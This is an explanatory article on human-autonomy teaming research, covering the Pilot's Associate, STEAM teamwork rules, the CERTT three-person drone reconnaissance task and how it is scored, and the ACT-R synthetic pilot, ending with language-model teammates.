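# Synthetic agent teammates in human-autonomy teaming research

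## What makes a software agent a team member

Human-autonomy teaming research studies teams in which at least one person and one autonomous software agent hold distinct roles and depend on each other to finish a task. The field grew largely out of military aviation, where engineers in the 1980s began to design an "electronic crewmember" for fighter cockpits. It draws on human factors (the study of how people work with machines), the psychology of teams and artificial intelligence. Its best-documented experiments used a synthetic teammate, a software agent in a role that a person would otherwise hold. The agent piloted a simulated reconnaissance drone in a crew with a human navigator and a human photographer.

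### Teams, taskwork and teamwork

People can coordinate without being a team. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) illustrates this with an example from earlier theorists. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and signals but have different destinations, whereas drivers in a convoy cooperate to reach a common goal. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) takes a fuller definition from management research, in which team members also depend on each other's tasks, have separate roles and work inside a larger organization that sets their objectives. Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, notes that members of effective teams avoid confusion over who does what but still back each other up, so an agent needs some understanding of the whole task as well as its own part.

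Taskwork is doing one's own job, which a person can do alone, as when a copilot reads the altimeter. Teamwork is managing how the jobs depend on each other, as when the copilot notices that the captain has missed a radio call and repeats it.

Much of teamwork is coordination, which means getting the right information to the right teammate at the right time and in the right order. Researchers distinguish between pushing information, which is sending what a teammate needs before being asked, and pulling it, which is asking for it. The distinction is useful because a member who pushes well must anticipate what a teammate will need, and experimenters can count the messages. In the studies of human crews that Lyons and colleagues review, teams whose members volunteered information generally did better, and strong teams asked fewer questions but still got all the information they needed.

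On the usual account, people can anticipate each other in this way because they have a shared mental model, which means that their understandings of the task, the equipment, their roles and each other agree. This does not require everyone to know everything. Lyons and colleagues point out that a team that pooled all its knowledge would have too many messages to handle and little reason to keep separate specialists.

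### An autopilot and a copilot

An autopilot and a copilot can both hold an aircraft on course, but the pilot works with each differently. The autopilot is under supervisory control, which means a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. Lyons and colleagues liken setting its heading and altitude to choosing a floor in an elevator. A copilot has their own duties, follows the flight without waiting for instructions and speaks up when something looks wrong. The pilot can't check every decision the copilot makes and doesn't try to. If software took over the copilot's whole role, rather than a few chores, the pilot would need to rely on it in the same way.

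Lyons and colleagues require an agent in a human-autonomy team to have a high level of agency, meaning both the capability and the authority to act without waiting for a human command. They distinguish automation, which repeats fixed behavior in a setting its designers foresaw, from autonomous systems, which can respond to situations outside their design and improve over time. The parent organization still chooses the mission, while the agent has discretion over more immediate goals. Their four other requirements are that the agent communicate, make its intent understandable, share a mental model with its human teammates and be interdependent with them.

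The boundary between automation and autonomy is not firm. All machines run algorithms, and Lyons and colleagues concede that the difference depends on the observer. A humanlike manner does not settle whether a machine is autonomous either. People respond socially to Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, though it has almost no autonomy. A warehouse cart may choose its own goals and routes without anyone forming a social tie to it.

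Some definitions go further and build good teamwork into the concept. Funke, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, cite a definition on which an autonomous teammate must be able to assume a role and communicate on behalf of that role, for teamwork as well as taskwork. Read strictly, this would disqualify any agent that communicates badly, and then no experiment could ever turn up an autonomous agent that was a poor teammate. For experiments a looser standard is more useful: the agent holds a role and acts in it without step-by-step direction, and the quality of its teamwork is left open as the thing to measure. (Whether such an agent deserves the word "teammate" is a separate quarrel, and a live one.)

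Researchers can study teams of people and agents before a working agent exists by running a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Cooke describes one set in a collapsed building modeled in the video game Minecraft, where a rescuer outside with a map exchanged text messages with a "robot" searching for victims inside. This method lets experimenters learn what people need from an agent before engineers decide how to build it.

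### The electronic crewmember

The first large attempt at such a machine was the Pilot's Associate, which the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, established in 1985 to help the lone pilot of a fighter make decisions. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe it as a set of cooperating knowledge-based programs. One assessor tracked the world outside the aircraft, and another tracked the aircraft's own systems. A tactics planner responded to immediate threats, and a mission planner worked out how those threats affected the plan from the preflight briefing. A fifth program handled all communication between the system and the pilot.

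Lockheed built an air-to-air version of the Pilot's Associate, and McDonnell Aircraft built an air-to-ground one. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a history of three DARPA projects, Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission as the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. It needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, which was unsurprising at that stage because the planners were counting on faster computers.

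The designers' rules for how pilot and machine should interact are more telling for the idea of a team. They appear in Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop. The pilot was in charge and could approve or reject a plan before the mission, or during it simply by acting. The system had to save the pilot more effort than it took to control. One rule reversed supervisory control by requiring the machine to monitor the pilot. The designers also wanted the machine to stay quiet when appropriate. Pilots described making a weak backseater go "cold mike", which meant doing the job without talking, and a machine that constantly needed updates from the pilot would have been worse than no help.

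The system never reached an operational cockpit. Lockheed's team found that the separate programs, each with its own objective, sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, so they devised a "plan and goal graph" to infer what the pilot was trying to do and match the advice to it. As Good Science Project recounts, the software still could not recognize certain maneuvers or accurately predict the geometry that would follow from them, and by about 1991 the project's fate was clear. The US Army applied the idea to helicopters in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes as a five-year, $80 million program.

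When US Air Force researchers presented the idea in London and Swansea in 1987, people at both meetings asked whether the pilot was always in charge, whether pilot and machine were really a team, and why anyone needed the pilot at all. These questions led to workshops on the "human-electronic crew" in Ingolstadt in 1988 and 1990 and in Cambridge in 1994. The workshops brought together pilots, cockpit designers and AI specialists, including some from French, British and German projects with similar aims.

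Workshop participants disagreed about who should be in charge. One working group in 1990 concluded that designers could not expect the pilot to be in control in all circumstances. Four years later, according to the proceedings, *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995), the aircrew accepted an electronic crewmember on condition that it did nothing unexpected and that they were always in charge. Another recurring problem was how much human crews communicate without words. "A glance is a high bandwidth channel," someone said in 1990, and no electronic crewmember had that channel. Adding a second human made matters harder still. Chris Miller and Victor Riley, who worked on the Army's two-seat helicopter program, warned at Cambridge that when the machine sent messages to the junior crew member, orders relayed from the senior member needed to be kept separate from the machine's own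 suggestions.

### Simulated pilots and rules for teamwork

The Pilot's Associate was called a crewmember but was closer to an adviser, since it shared one pilot's job and had no separate seat. Software did a pilot's whole job in simulated combat, because the armed forces wanted training battles with far more aircraft than they had people to fly them. TacAir-Soar was an automated pilot for such battles, named after Soar, a general framework for building rule-based agents. It could pursue complex goals in real time, communicate with people and other simulated forces, and accept new orders in flight. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the 1997 Synthetic Theater of War exercise for 48 hours without a break.

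Agents that were competent pilots individually did not always work well as a team. Tambe worked on helicopter pilot agents, also written in Soar, and listed what went wrong in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. A company commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. One agent finished processing its orders early and set off while its teammates were still at base. Another destroyed an enemy vehicle but didn't report it, so the company planned a detour around a threat that no longer existed.

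The programmers first responded to these teamwork failures by adding a special coordination plan for each one, but new failures kept appearing as the missions grew. Tambe traced the problem to how each agent represented its work. The program listed the agent's own activities but did not mark which were team activities or who else was taking part, so an agent could end a joint action as if it were acting alone.

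Tambe's alternative, called STEAM, gave every agent the same general model of teamwork in about 300 rules, none of them specific to helicopters. The model rests on the theory of joint intentions. A team Θ has a joint persistent goal, JPG(Θ, p, q), where p is the completion of some team action and q is a condition that makes the action worth pursuing. The members mutually believe that p is not yet achieved, and they mutually want it achieved. The third and most important condition is that each member stays committed until all of them mutually believe that p is done, impossible or no longer relevant. A member who privately discovers that the goal is finished or hopeless must make that known to the others before leaving.

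Under this model, the commander at the battle position must message the company before turning for home. The lost scout cannot send a message after crashing, so STEAM also has agents monitor whether whoever is responsible for a subtask can still do it, and reassign the subtask if not. Messages have drawbacks and risks, so the agents weigh these against the harm of teammates acting on different beliefs. Tambe used the same rules for attack helicopters, transport helicopters with escorts, and simulated soccer.

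STEAM showed that programmers could code the rules for teamwork separately from those for the task. But the teammates in these trials were other programs that followed the same rules and formal commitments. A human teammate has not agreed to those commitments, may not signal a change of mind, and reads meaning into silence.

### Ten challenges

People's side of the arrangement was the concern of David Woods and other researchers who had studied how pilots cope with cockpit automation. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, asked for two properties from the start of design: people must be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it smoothly. Two years later Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, widened this into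 an account of what any joint activity demands. It begins with a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals, to repair misunderstandings and to give notice before dropping out. From there they derived ten requirements for an agent:

1. Enter into a Basic Compact and help maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share.
2. Model the other participants' intentions and actions.
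3. Be predictable, and be able to predict teammates.
4. Be open to redirection.
5. Make its own status and intentions obvious.
6. Observe and interpret teammates' signals.
7. Negotiate goals when the situation changes.
8. Plan collaboratively, with every plan open to revision.
9. Help direct teammates' attention to what matters.
10. Help keep down the cost of coordinating.

The list was argued from experience with cockpits and command posts, and nobody had tested it as a whole. Some of its items also conflict. An agent that adapts to its operator's style becomes harder for the operator to predict. An agent that reports its status fully may overwhelm the people it is meant to help, and the standard engineering solution, an alarm at a fixed threshold, tends to go off too early or too late. Klein and colleagues thought that no automation foreseeable at the time could enter fully into the compact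 that people make with each other, but they could imagine agents becoming team members in the way a young child or a novice can. The requirements don't depend on that judgment, which was about the software of 2004.

One of their examples returns to the autopilot. When ice builds up on one wing, the automation compensates for the uneven lift, and does so well and invisibly until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew may then take over late and unprepared, as the aircraft lurches. The automation did its own task well for most of the flight, but this left the crew in a worse position. Funke and colleagues make the general point that a team's effectiveness is more than the sum of its members' separate abilities. Neither the Pilot's Associate nor STEAM had tested how far this holds when an agent fills one position on a team and people fill the others, so they did not show whether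 such a team works well if the agent does its own job well.

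## The three-person drone task and how its teamwork is scored

To find out whether a crew can do badly while its members do their own jobs well, researchers need a task that nobody can finish alone and scores that separate the crew's teamwork from each member's skill. Nancy Cooke's research group in Mesa, Arizona, developed both. In the group's remotely piloted aircraft task, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer fly a simulated drone reconnaissance mission. The group ran the task in its CERTT (Cognitive Engineering Research on Team Tasks) laboratory, which opened in 1997. The laboratory had completed ten major studies by the time of the final report on the synthetic pilot, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016). The simulation reproduces the teamwork of drone operations but simplifies the equipment, so a newcomer can learn a role in under two hours.

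### A forty-minute mission

The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point along it. The pilot controls the aircraft's heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer sets the camera, takes the pictures and monitors the camera equipment. All three can see the aircraft's current heading, speed and altitude, but each also has displays that the others lack.

The crew's goal is to take good photographs of as many ground targets as possible in 40 minutes. The targets lie inside restricted operating zones, which the aircraft must enter and leave at set points. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), which reviews three of the experiments, an ordinary mission has 11 to 13 targets in five zones, and a high-workload mission has 20 targets in seven. The navigator must keep the route clear of hazards.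 A mission ends early if the crew believes it has finished.

A typical experiment consists of five missions in one session of about seven hours, with the high-workload mission last. Participants first study slides about all three roles and take a short test. They then fly a practice mission while an experimenter checks off the skills they have mastered. After each real mission, they can see the crew's score and all three individual scores next to the averages of earlier crews.

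In the experiment with the synthetic pilot, crew members communicated only by text chat. The sender typed a message, selected one or both teammates and pressed a key. A button lit up on the recipient's console, and the recipient held down another key to read the message. The software therefore recorded when each message was sent and when it was opened, and the delay between the two turned out to matter. Experimenters watched the crew's screens from separate consoles, where they logged important messages and could add a target or cut a communication channel.

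### One target from start to finish

Suppose the next target is a point called H-area. The navigator first tells the pilot that it is a target, that airspeed there must be between 50 and 200 knots, that there is no altitude limit, and that the effective radius is five miles. The photographer can get a usable picture only within that radius of the target. Crews often abbreviate these messages heavily. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (2021), an Air Force Research Laboratory analysis of transcripts from three experiments, quotes the message "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5", which gives the speed limits, the altitude limits and the radius. Crews tended to settle on one order for these three items, but the order varied between crews.

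Next, the pilot and photographer negotiate altitude and airspeed. The photographer may need the aircraft above 3,000 feet, and the pilot has to fit that request within the navigator's limits. They need to agree early, because the photographer cannot take a good photograph while the altitude or airspeed is changing. A crew that waits until it reaches the edge of the radius will spend part of its time over the target climbing or slowing down.

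Once the aircraft is steady and within range, the photographer adjusts settings such as focus, zoom and shutter speed, takes the picture and compares it with a folder of good examples. The photographer then tells the other two whether the photograph is acceptable. The pilot needs that report to decide whether to head for the next point or go around again.

The researchers call this sequence information, negotiation, feedback. Crews can keep the three steps in order while spacing them very differently. They can also become confused when every message is correct. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) reproduces a participant guide that warns against splitting information across messages. In its example, the navigator tells the pilot that the next waypoint, SEL, is an exit. Before the navigator can add that SEL has no restrictions, the photographer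 asks the pilot to fly above 3,000 feet, meaning over the current target. The pilot may think the request applies to SEL, and then be more confused when the navigator adds that SEL has no restrictions.

### Points for the mission and for each target

A crew starts every mission with 1,000 points and loses points in four ways. *Cognitive Coordination on the Network Centric Battlefield* (Cooke and Myers, 2009) gives the formula. The table applies it to an invented crew that, in 40 minutes, took eight good photographs and reached 16 critical waypoints (targets and the entry and exit points of zones). Its three members together spent 384 seconds under an alarm and 600 seconds under a warning.

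| Component | Points lost | Invented crew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good photographs | 314.96 × (1 − photographs per minute) | 0.2 per minute | 252 |
| Critical waypoints | 318.63 × (1 − waypoints per minute) | 0.4 per minute | 191 |
| Alarms | 393.22 × √(alarm time ÷ mission time) | 0.16 of the mission | 157 |
| Warnings | 112.02 × √(warning time ÷ mission time) | 0.25 of the mission | 56 |

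The crew finishes with 344 points. The designers ranked photographs as the most important component, followed by critical waypoints, alarms and warnings. Alarms still have the largest multiplier, presumably because the four quantities are on different scales. Because the penalty grows with the square root of alarm time, the first moments of alarm lose the crew the most points, and a crew has to quadruple its alarm time to double the penalty.

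No crew comes near 1,000. A crew would have to take one photograph a minute to lose no points for photographs, and photographing 12 targets in 40 minutes is a rate of only 0.3 a minute. The mission score is therefore useful for comparing crews but means little as a percentage. Cooke's group adopted rates so that crews would not be penalized unfairly for busy missions. For example, a crew that photographs 12 of 20 targets has done more work than one that photographs nine of nine, though it has covered a smaller share.

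Each member also receives an individual score, which mostly measures taskwork. The pilot loses points for alarms and warnings, for straying off course and for departing from the navigator's route. The navigator loses points for leaving required waypoints out of the plan or routing the aircraft through hazards, and the photographer loses points for bad or duplicate pictures. These scores don't fully separate taskwork from teamwork, since a pilot who hears about a waypoint late may well fly off course.

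Target processing efficiency is scored separately for each target. The crew starts with 1,000 points, loses one for every second inside the target area and loses another 200 for a bad or missed photograph. A crew that arrives at the right height and speed and gets its picture in 50 seconds scores 950. A crew that takes 200 seconds because it has to correct its altitude first scores 800, and one that leaves after 50 seconds without a picture scores 750. This measure is more sensitive to teamwork than the mission score, because a crew that exchanges information on the way to the target has less left to do when it gets there. However, a photographer who is slow with the camera also lowers the score.

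### Ratings, messages and roadblocks

These scores measure what a crew achieved. Two experimenters also follow the crew's messages and rate its teamwork process at each target, usually from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). They consider whether the right information went to the right person in the right order, whether it arrived in time given the aircraft's position, and whether the messages were clear enough that nobody had to repeat them.

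The raters' guide that Lematta reproduces uses a scale from 0 to 4, with examples for each level. For example, a crew earns a 4 if the pilot asks the photographer to point out when the aircraft is too high or too fast, so that the pilot can remember the preferred settings, and the photographer agrees. A crew earns a 2 if it gets the work done but nobody acknowledges anything, which the guide says generally works well until a problem arises. It earns a 0 if it skips a waypoint and no one objects. The guide tells raters to judge process separately from results, since a crew may do everything right and still score badly for reasons such as weak knowledge or lack of skill.

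Two people using such a guide won't always agree. When Cooke and Myers had a second experimenter independently rate 70 targets, agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. In the later experiment with the synthetic pilot, Cooke and colleagues used a different statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, and got only 0.36, conventionally described as "fair". Averaging over many targets evens out some of the disagreement, but small differences in process ratings between groups of crews deserve little weight.

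Counting messages by type is more reliable. Experimenters tag messages as status updates, inquiries about others, repeated requests, suggestions, planning ahead, or positive, negative or unclear communication. Status updates count as pushing information, while inquiries and repeated requests count as pulling it. Chance-corrected agreement on these tags was 0.77.

Roadblocks test how a crew copes with surprises. During a mission, an experimenter may introduce a new target, disguise a target as a hazard or block messages from one member to another. The crew scores 1 if it overcomes the roadblock and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers use this score to measure team situation awareness, the crew's ability to notice and overcome a roadblock together. Asking each member afterward what they knew wouldn't measure this ability, because one person often sees the change and another has to act on it. Ideally,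 only the members whose help is needed get involved.

Researchers have to compare the proportion of roadblocks overcome instead of the raw number, because the aircraft's position triggers the roadblocks and a slow crew meets fewer of them. Blocked messages worked poorly as a test once crews were using chat. In one all-human experiment, crews largely failed to notice them, because a teammate whose messages are blocked looks much like one who is slow to reply.

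The emphasis on messages reflects interactive team cognition, a theory that grew out of the laboratory's earlier studies. It holds that a team's thinking lies more in its members' interaction than in their shared knowledge. On this view, a transcript is direct evidence of how a team thinks and is more informative than a quiz on what each member knows.

### The coordination score

A process rating depends on someone's judgment, whereas the coordination score uses only the clock. Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke introduced the approach in *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) as an alternative to measuring how far teammates' knowledge overlaps. For each target, the score κ compares two stretches of time that both end with the photographer's report:

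κ = (F − I) ÷ (F − N)

Here I is when the navigator gives the information, N is when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and F is when the feedback occurs. The numerator is the time from information to feedback, and the denominator is the time from negotiation to feedback.

Suppose a crew's navigator sends the information 20 seconds after the clock starts, the pilot and photographer negotiate at 80 seconds, and the photographer reports a good picture at 140 seconds. The time from information to feedback is 120 seconds and the time from negotiation to feedback is 60, so κ is 120 ÷ 60, or 2. In a second crew, the pilot and photographer settle on an altitude at 20 seconds, before hearing the limits. The navigator's information arrives at 80 seconds and the photographer's report at 140, so κ is 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5.

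A value above 1 therefore means the information came before the negotiation, as the procedure requires. A value below 1 means the pilot and photographer negotiated first and may have had to revise what they agreed. A value of exactly 1 means the information and the negotiation came at the same time.

A higher score isn't necessarily better. If the first crew had waited until 130 seconds to negotiate, only ten seconds before the report, its κ would have been 12. The score also doesn't measure speed, so a crew that took twice as long over every step would still get a 2. It is mainly useful for following one crew from target to target, to see whether its timing holds steady, drifts or recovers after a disturbance. A related measure, determinism, uses only the times of messages and shows how much their pattern repeats.

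### From headsets to chat

For its first decade, the laboratory had crews talk over headsets. Cooke and Myers switched to text so that the planned synthetic pilot would not need to recognize speech, and because military command centers were using chat more. The transcripts would also give the agent's developers examples of crew language. But the switch might alter the teamwork the task was supposed to measure, so they first ran an experiment with all-human crews.

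Twenty crews of three took part, ten communicating by voice and ten by chat. The members did not know one another. The pilot entered from the other side of the building, sat in a separate room and did not meet the other two until the end. Each crew flew four ordinary missions and then one with 20 targets.

Unlike speech, which is heard immediately, chat messages waited an average of 10.5 seconds before the recipient opened them. Pilots took about 7 seconds, while navigators and photographers took 12 or 13. The average fell with practice, from 14 seconds in the first mission to 9 in the fourth. Even the shorter delay matters when the pilot and photographer have to agree on an altitude before the aircraft reaches the target.

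The mission scores of the voice and chat groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.46), but this does not show that the medium makes no difference. The voice crews averaged higher in every mission, and with only ten crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Process ratings were also higher for voice than for chat (2.39 and 1.88 on a scale from 0 to 4), though not significantly. Photographers did score significantly worse in chat. Their job depends heavily on quick exchanges with the pilot, so one would expect a delay to affect them in particular.

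Chat crews had significantly lower coordination scores (κ) than voice crews. A lower κ means that the gap between the navigator's information and the negotiation was shorter, relative to the time the crew then took to finish the target. The chat crews' timing was also more stable from one target to the next. Cooke and colleagues say that the voice crews coordinated differently, not necessarily better. Across all the crews, though, shorter delays went with higher mission scores.

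Cooke and Myers also tested what participants knew about the task and about each other's need for information. They found no significant correlation between knowledge after the first mission and the crew's score in the fourth. This fits the theory of interactive team cognition but is weak evidence for it, because only 17 crews had usable knowledge data and one of the correlations was fairly large, at 0.42.

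Chat was still a reasonable choice for testing a synthetic pilot, provided that the all-human crews used it too. But the experiment shows that results from the chat studies may not hold for a crew on an intercom.

### What the task leaves out

The participants were mostly university students, with some local residents. They were paid ten dollars an hour, with a $100 bonus for each member of the best crew, and learned their roles on the day of the experiment. The results show how beginners coordinate under time pressure, but experienced military crews might be more or less tolerant of an awkward teammate because of their procedures and habits.

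The crews also worked together only briefly. Scores usually level off after about four missions, so one session is enough to learn the task, but it can't show what happens when people work with the same partner for months, learn its weaknesses and decide how far to rely on it. Lematta's experiment ran longer than most, but it only brought crews back for a second session after a week or two.

In the chat version of the task, the crew communicates by typing, which removes much of what people use to coordinate. Crew members cannot hear hesitation in a voice, interrupt with a shout, or exchange glances, which a synthetic pilot could not do anyway. Because a human pilot loses these advantages, chat narrows the gap between a human pilot and a synthetic one.

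## How the synthetic pilot was built

Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory spent more than a decade building a synthetic pilot for the drone task. Their practical motive was that team training requires every member to be present, and when someone is missing, the organization has to pay an expert to fill in. Myers (2016) points out in *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates* that tutoring software had worked well for individual students of algebra and physics but can't replace a missing team member. An agent that could do so would let the rest of the crew practice.

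The agent would also help experimenters. Crews of three beginners vary enormously in how they coordinate, which makes it hard to trace an effect to its cause. Cooke and Myers expected that an agent in one seat, sending and requesting information in a set way, would make the other two vary less. They were interested in training that drills a crew in a fixed pattern of coordination, which the crew should learn quickly but find hard to adapt. They were also interested in training that keeps disrupting the crew, so that it has to find new patterns.

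The project also had a theoretical motive. If a team's thinking lies in its members' interaction, as interactive team cognition holds, then a pilot who flies well but communicates badly should hurt the whole crew. Cooke and colleagues predicted that the agent would do better on its own than as a teammate. They expected it to time messages and interruptions badly, give struggling teammates little help, and fail to adjust to different people.

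### A program with human limits

The laboratory built the agent in ACT-R, a theory of human thinking implemented as software. ACT-R separates facts from skills. Each fact has a level of activation, which rises when the fact is relevant to the current situation, and the program retrieves the most active fact from memory. Skills are condition-action rules. For example, a rule for the drone task might be to click the button that lowers the airspeed if the goal is to set the airspeed and the display shows a value above the limit. Separate modules handle vision, hand movements and the current goal.

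ACT-R also predicts how long each step takes a person. For mouse movements, it uses Fitts's law, under which the time to reach a button grows with the logarithm of the button's distance divided by its width. The agent therefore takes longer to click a small, distant button than a large, nearby one, as a human pilot would.

Ordinary AI software has no such limits and might fly the drone faster. Cooke and Myers compared it to chess programs, which may beat a master but no master would mistake for a human opponent. Myers argues that trainees who practice with a partner that responds instantly and never makes mistakes will expect the same in the field, whereas one that forgets and takes time to respond, as people do, will prepare them for human colleagues. He also thought that human constraints would help developers find workable designs, especially for language. Another reason for using ACT-R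 was that many people in the laboratory already knew it.

The argument about flawless partners depends on the agent's mistakes and delays resembling a person's. Cooke and Myers checked this for the flight controls by having five people and the model repeatedly set the airspeed, altitude, course and waypoint. The average time per setting typically differed by about a second between the people and the model, and the time between clicks by 0.03 seconds. The match is close, but the test was small and covered only button pressing. The developers had relaxed the human constraints on the parts of the agent that decided what to say and when, in order to get a complete system working.

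### From the navigator's message to a reply

The agent had four main components: language comprehension, language generation and dialogue, task behavior, and a situation model that linked the other three. The navigator might write that the next waypoint is TKE, that it is a target, and that airspeed there must be between 50 and 200 knots, but forget to give the effective radius.

The comprehension component reads the message one word at a time. Each word activates the grammatical patterns it could belong to, and the program picks the best fit given the earlier words and the situation. If a later word shows that the choice was wrong, the program adjusts what it has built without rereading. For example, it might treat "airspeed" as the main noun in a phrase, then make it a modifier when the next word is "restriction". The developers avoided rereading partly because it takes longer as sentences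 grow, and a pilot has to keep up with messages.

The result goes into the situation model, a running record of the aircraft, its settings and position, and the waypoints. The record now contains TKE and its speed limits, so the task component can act on them.

For every control, the task component checks the current setting, obtains the desired one and makes a change if they differ, so the developers could reuse many of the same rules for altitude, speed, course and waypoint. Here it finds that the waypoint queued on the screen, say SEL, isn't TKE. The pilot's console lists 109 waypoints alphabetically, with one button to go forward and one to go back, so the agent has to work out which to press. The developers modeled this step on people too, storing the alphabet in six chunks that follow the phrasing of the alphabet song. The agent compares the two names letter by letter until it finds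 a difference. T comes after S, so it clicks forward to TKE, confirms the choice, sets the new course and adjusts the speed if necessary.

The agent still needs the radius. Its dialogue manager tracks conversational obligations among crew members, such as the obligation to answer a question. When the agent asks the navigator for the radius, it records that an answer is due, so if the navigator types only "5", the agent can interpret that as the radius. A timer stops the agent from asking again too soon. To word the question, the generation component retrieves a whole-message template and fills in its one or two blanks. It ranks a set of constraints by importance and chooses the message that least violates the most important ones. The ranking can change with the situation, so the wording varies.

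Because the components share one rule system, they have to take turns, except for the situation model, whose rules can run at any time. For example, the agent can't read and adjust the controls at the same time. People have trouble doing two things at once too, but a person can stop partway through a message when an alarm sounds, whereas each of the agent's components runs until it finishes.

### Message templates and other limits

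The agent had about 2,400 rules and a lexicon of 58,000 words, which made it one of the largest models of human thinking ever built. ACT-R was designed for small models of single laboratory tasks. Calculating the activation of so many words at once would have overwhelmed the computer, so the developers moved the agent's memory into a database.

Cooke and colleagues report that the agent's overall score was 889 out of 1,000 in 120 test runs with simple programs as its teammates. Human pilots in the later experiment averaged 767. The comparison probably favors the agent, because simple programs phrase things far more predictably than people do.

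Getting the agent into a human crew took much longer than planned. Cooke and Myers hoped in 2009 to have it flying with people by the end of the year, but the Air Force's basic research office did not fund the third year of the project. Firewalls later made it hard to link the agent in Dayton, Ohio, to the laboratory in Arizona, so the researchers moved its hardware and software to the laboratory. They also had to rewrite the task software, which did not run properly on the laboratory's new computers.

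In trial flights with researchers as the crew, the agent had trouble with the many ways people phrase things. Cooke and colleagues were eager to reach the questions about teamwork, so they gave participants message templates instead of spending longer improving the agent's language. The navigator was told to put everything about a waypoint into one message, in full sentences. Both human members were told to avoid abbreviations such as "A", which could mean airspeed or altitude, and not to assume that their teammates were native English speakers.

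The instructions also warned that the agent would probably not recognize "haere" as a misspelling of H-area, because it is too close to the familiar word "here". The agent could look up misspelled words by their letters and by groups of two or three letters. This helps with many errors, but "haere" shares two letter pairs with "here" and only one with "H-area". A human pilot expecting a waypoint name would probably guess correctly. Although the agent's clicks were humanlike, some of its misunderstandings were not, which weakens the case for it as a realistic training partner. In four of the 50 missions it later flew with people, the agent also stopped interacting with them even though their messages were clear and timely.

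A more serious gap was that the situation model held little about the navigator's and photographer's tasks. In 2009 Cooke and Myers listed "representing other minds" among the unfinished work, and in 2016 Myers still described the situation model as limited to language and some task situations. Such an agent can respond when the photographer asks for more altitude, but it has little basis for anticipating that the photographer will soon need an altitude settled.

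Myers says the agent cost millions of dollars. Even if replacing one of three crew members cut training costs by a third, the savings would probably take more than a decade to cover the development costs. Other tasks could reuse the language comprehension component, but developers would have to rebuild the controls and much of the dialogue. Myers advises connecting an agent to its task early rather than building its components in isolation.

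The project released its software under an open-source license, as SourceForge's *Synthetic Teammate* page shows. Work on such a pilot continued at Aptima, which was developing an agent for the same three-role task with the Air Force laboratory and the contractor L3Harris, according to its *How do you ensure the reliability of an intelligent agent?* (2020). The three partners were also building tools to run large numbers of missions and check the agent's behavior at each step.

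### Building such an agent now

Instead of writing 2,400 rules by hand, a developer today could use a learned policy, in which the agent flies many simulated missions and adjusts its behavior to score better. This suits the flying, but learning teamwork requires partners, and people can't fly thousands of practice missions. The agent can practice with copies of itself, but it may develop habits that work only with those copies. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) describes an agent trained with copies of itself for a cooperative game based on the video game Overcooked. It behaved so rigidly that human players had to concentrate on avoiding collisions with it instead of planning together.

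Justus and Baber suggest using language models as practice partners in place of people. They tested the idea in a grid game where a hunter could catch a hare alone for one point, or two hunters could catch a stag together for five points each. The two larger models they tried agreed fairly well with expert judges' choices, scoring 0.60 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Thirty human participants scored 0.07. This is a mixed result for practice partners, because an agent that has practiced only with expert-like partners may be unprepared for beginners. Instructing the models to be cautious or bold made their choices vary more, as people's do. However, the prompts gave the models all the distances they needed, whereas members of a drone crew have to get much of their information from each other.

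A language model could also handle the pilot's communication, replacing the lexicon, grammar and templates. It would have little trouble with "haere" or a cryptic list of speed and altitude limits. It would not have to control the aircraft directly. Crase found in *AI Large Language Models for control of Uncrewed Aerial Systems* that most existing systems put special software between the model and the drone, because early models often called programming tools that did not exist. Later models write control code more reliably.

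*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) describes a design in which the language model flies the drone and requests help from a supervising human pilot when necessary, for example after a bird strike. This is closer to supervisory control than to a crew, since the pilot oversees the model instead of doing a separate job alongside it.

For the three-person drone task, it would make sense to keep much of the old division of labor. Conventional software could hold the heading, altitude and speed. The language model would turn incoming messages into entries in a structured record of waypoints and limits, and write the replies. The agent would then not have to rely on the model to recall the limits correctly from a long conversation. The aircraft could also keep maneuvering while the model read messages, whereas the ACT-R pilot had to alternate between the two.

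### Language models working with people

No one appears to have published a study that repeats the drone task with a language model as the pilot. The closest recent example of a stand-in for training comes from Singapore's air force. Its trainee air traffic controllers practice with staff who play the pilots and other controllers, but a shortage of these staff limits training. *ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes over these roles. It transcribes the trainee's speech, uses a language model to extract the instruction, speaks a suitable reply and moves the simulated aircraft accordingly.

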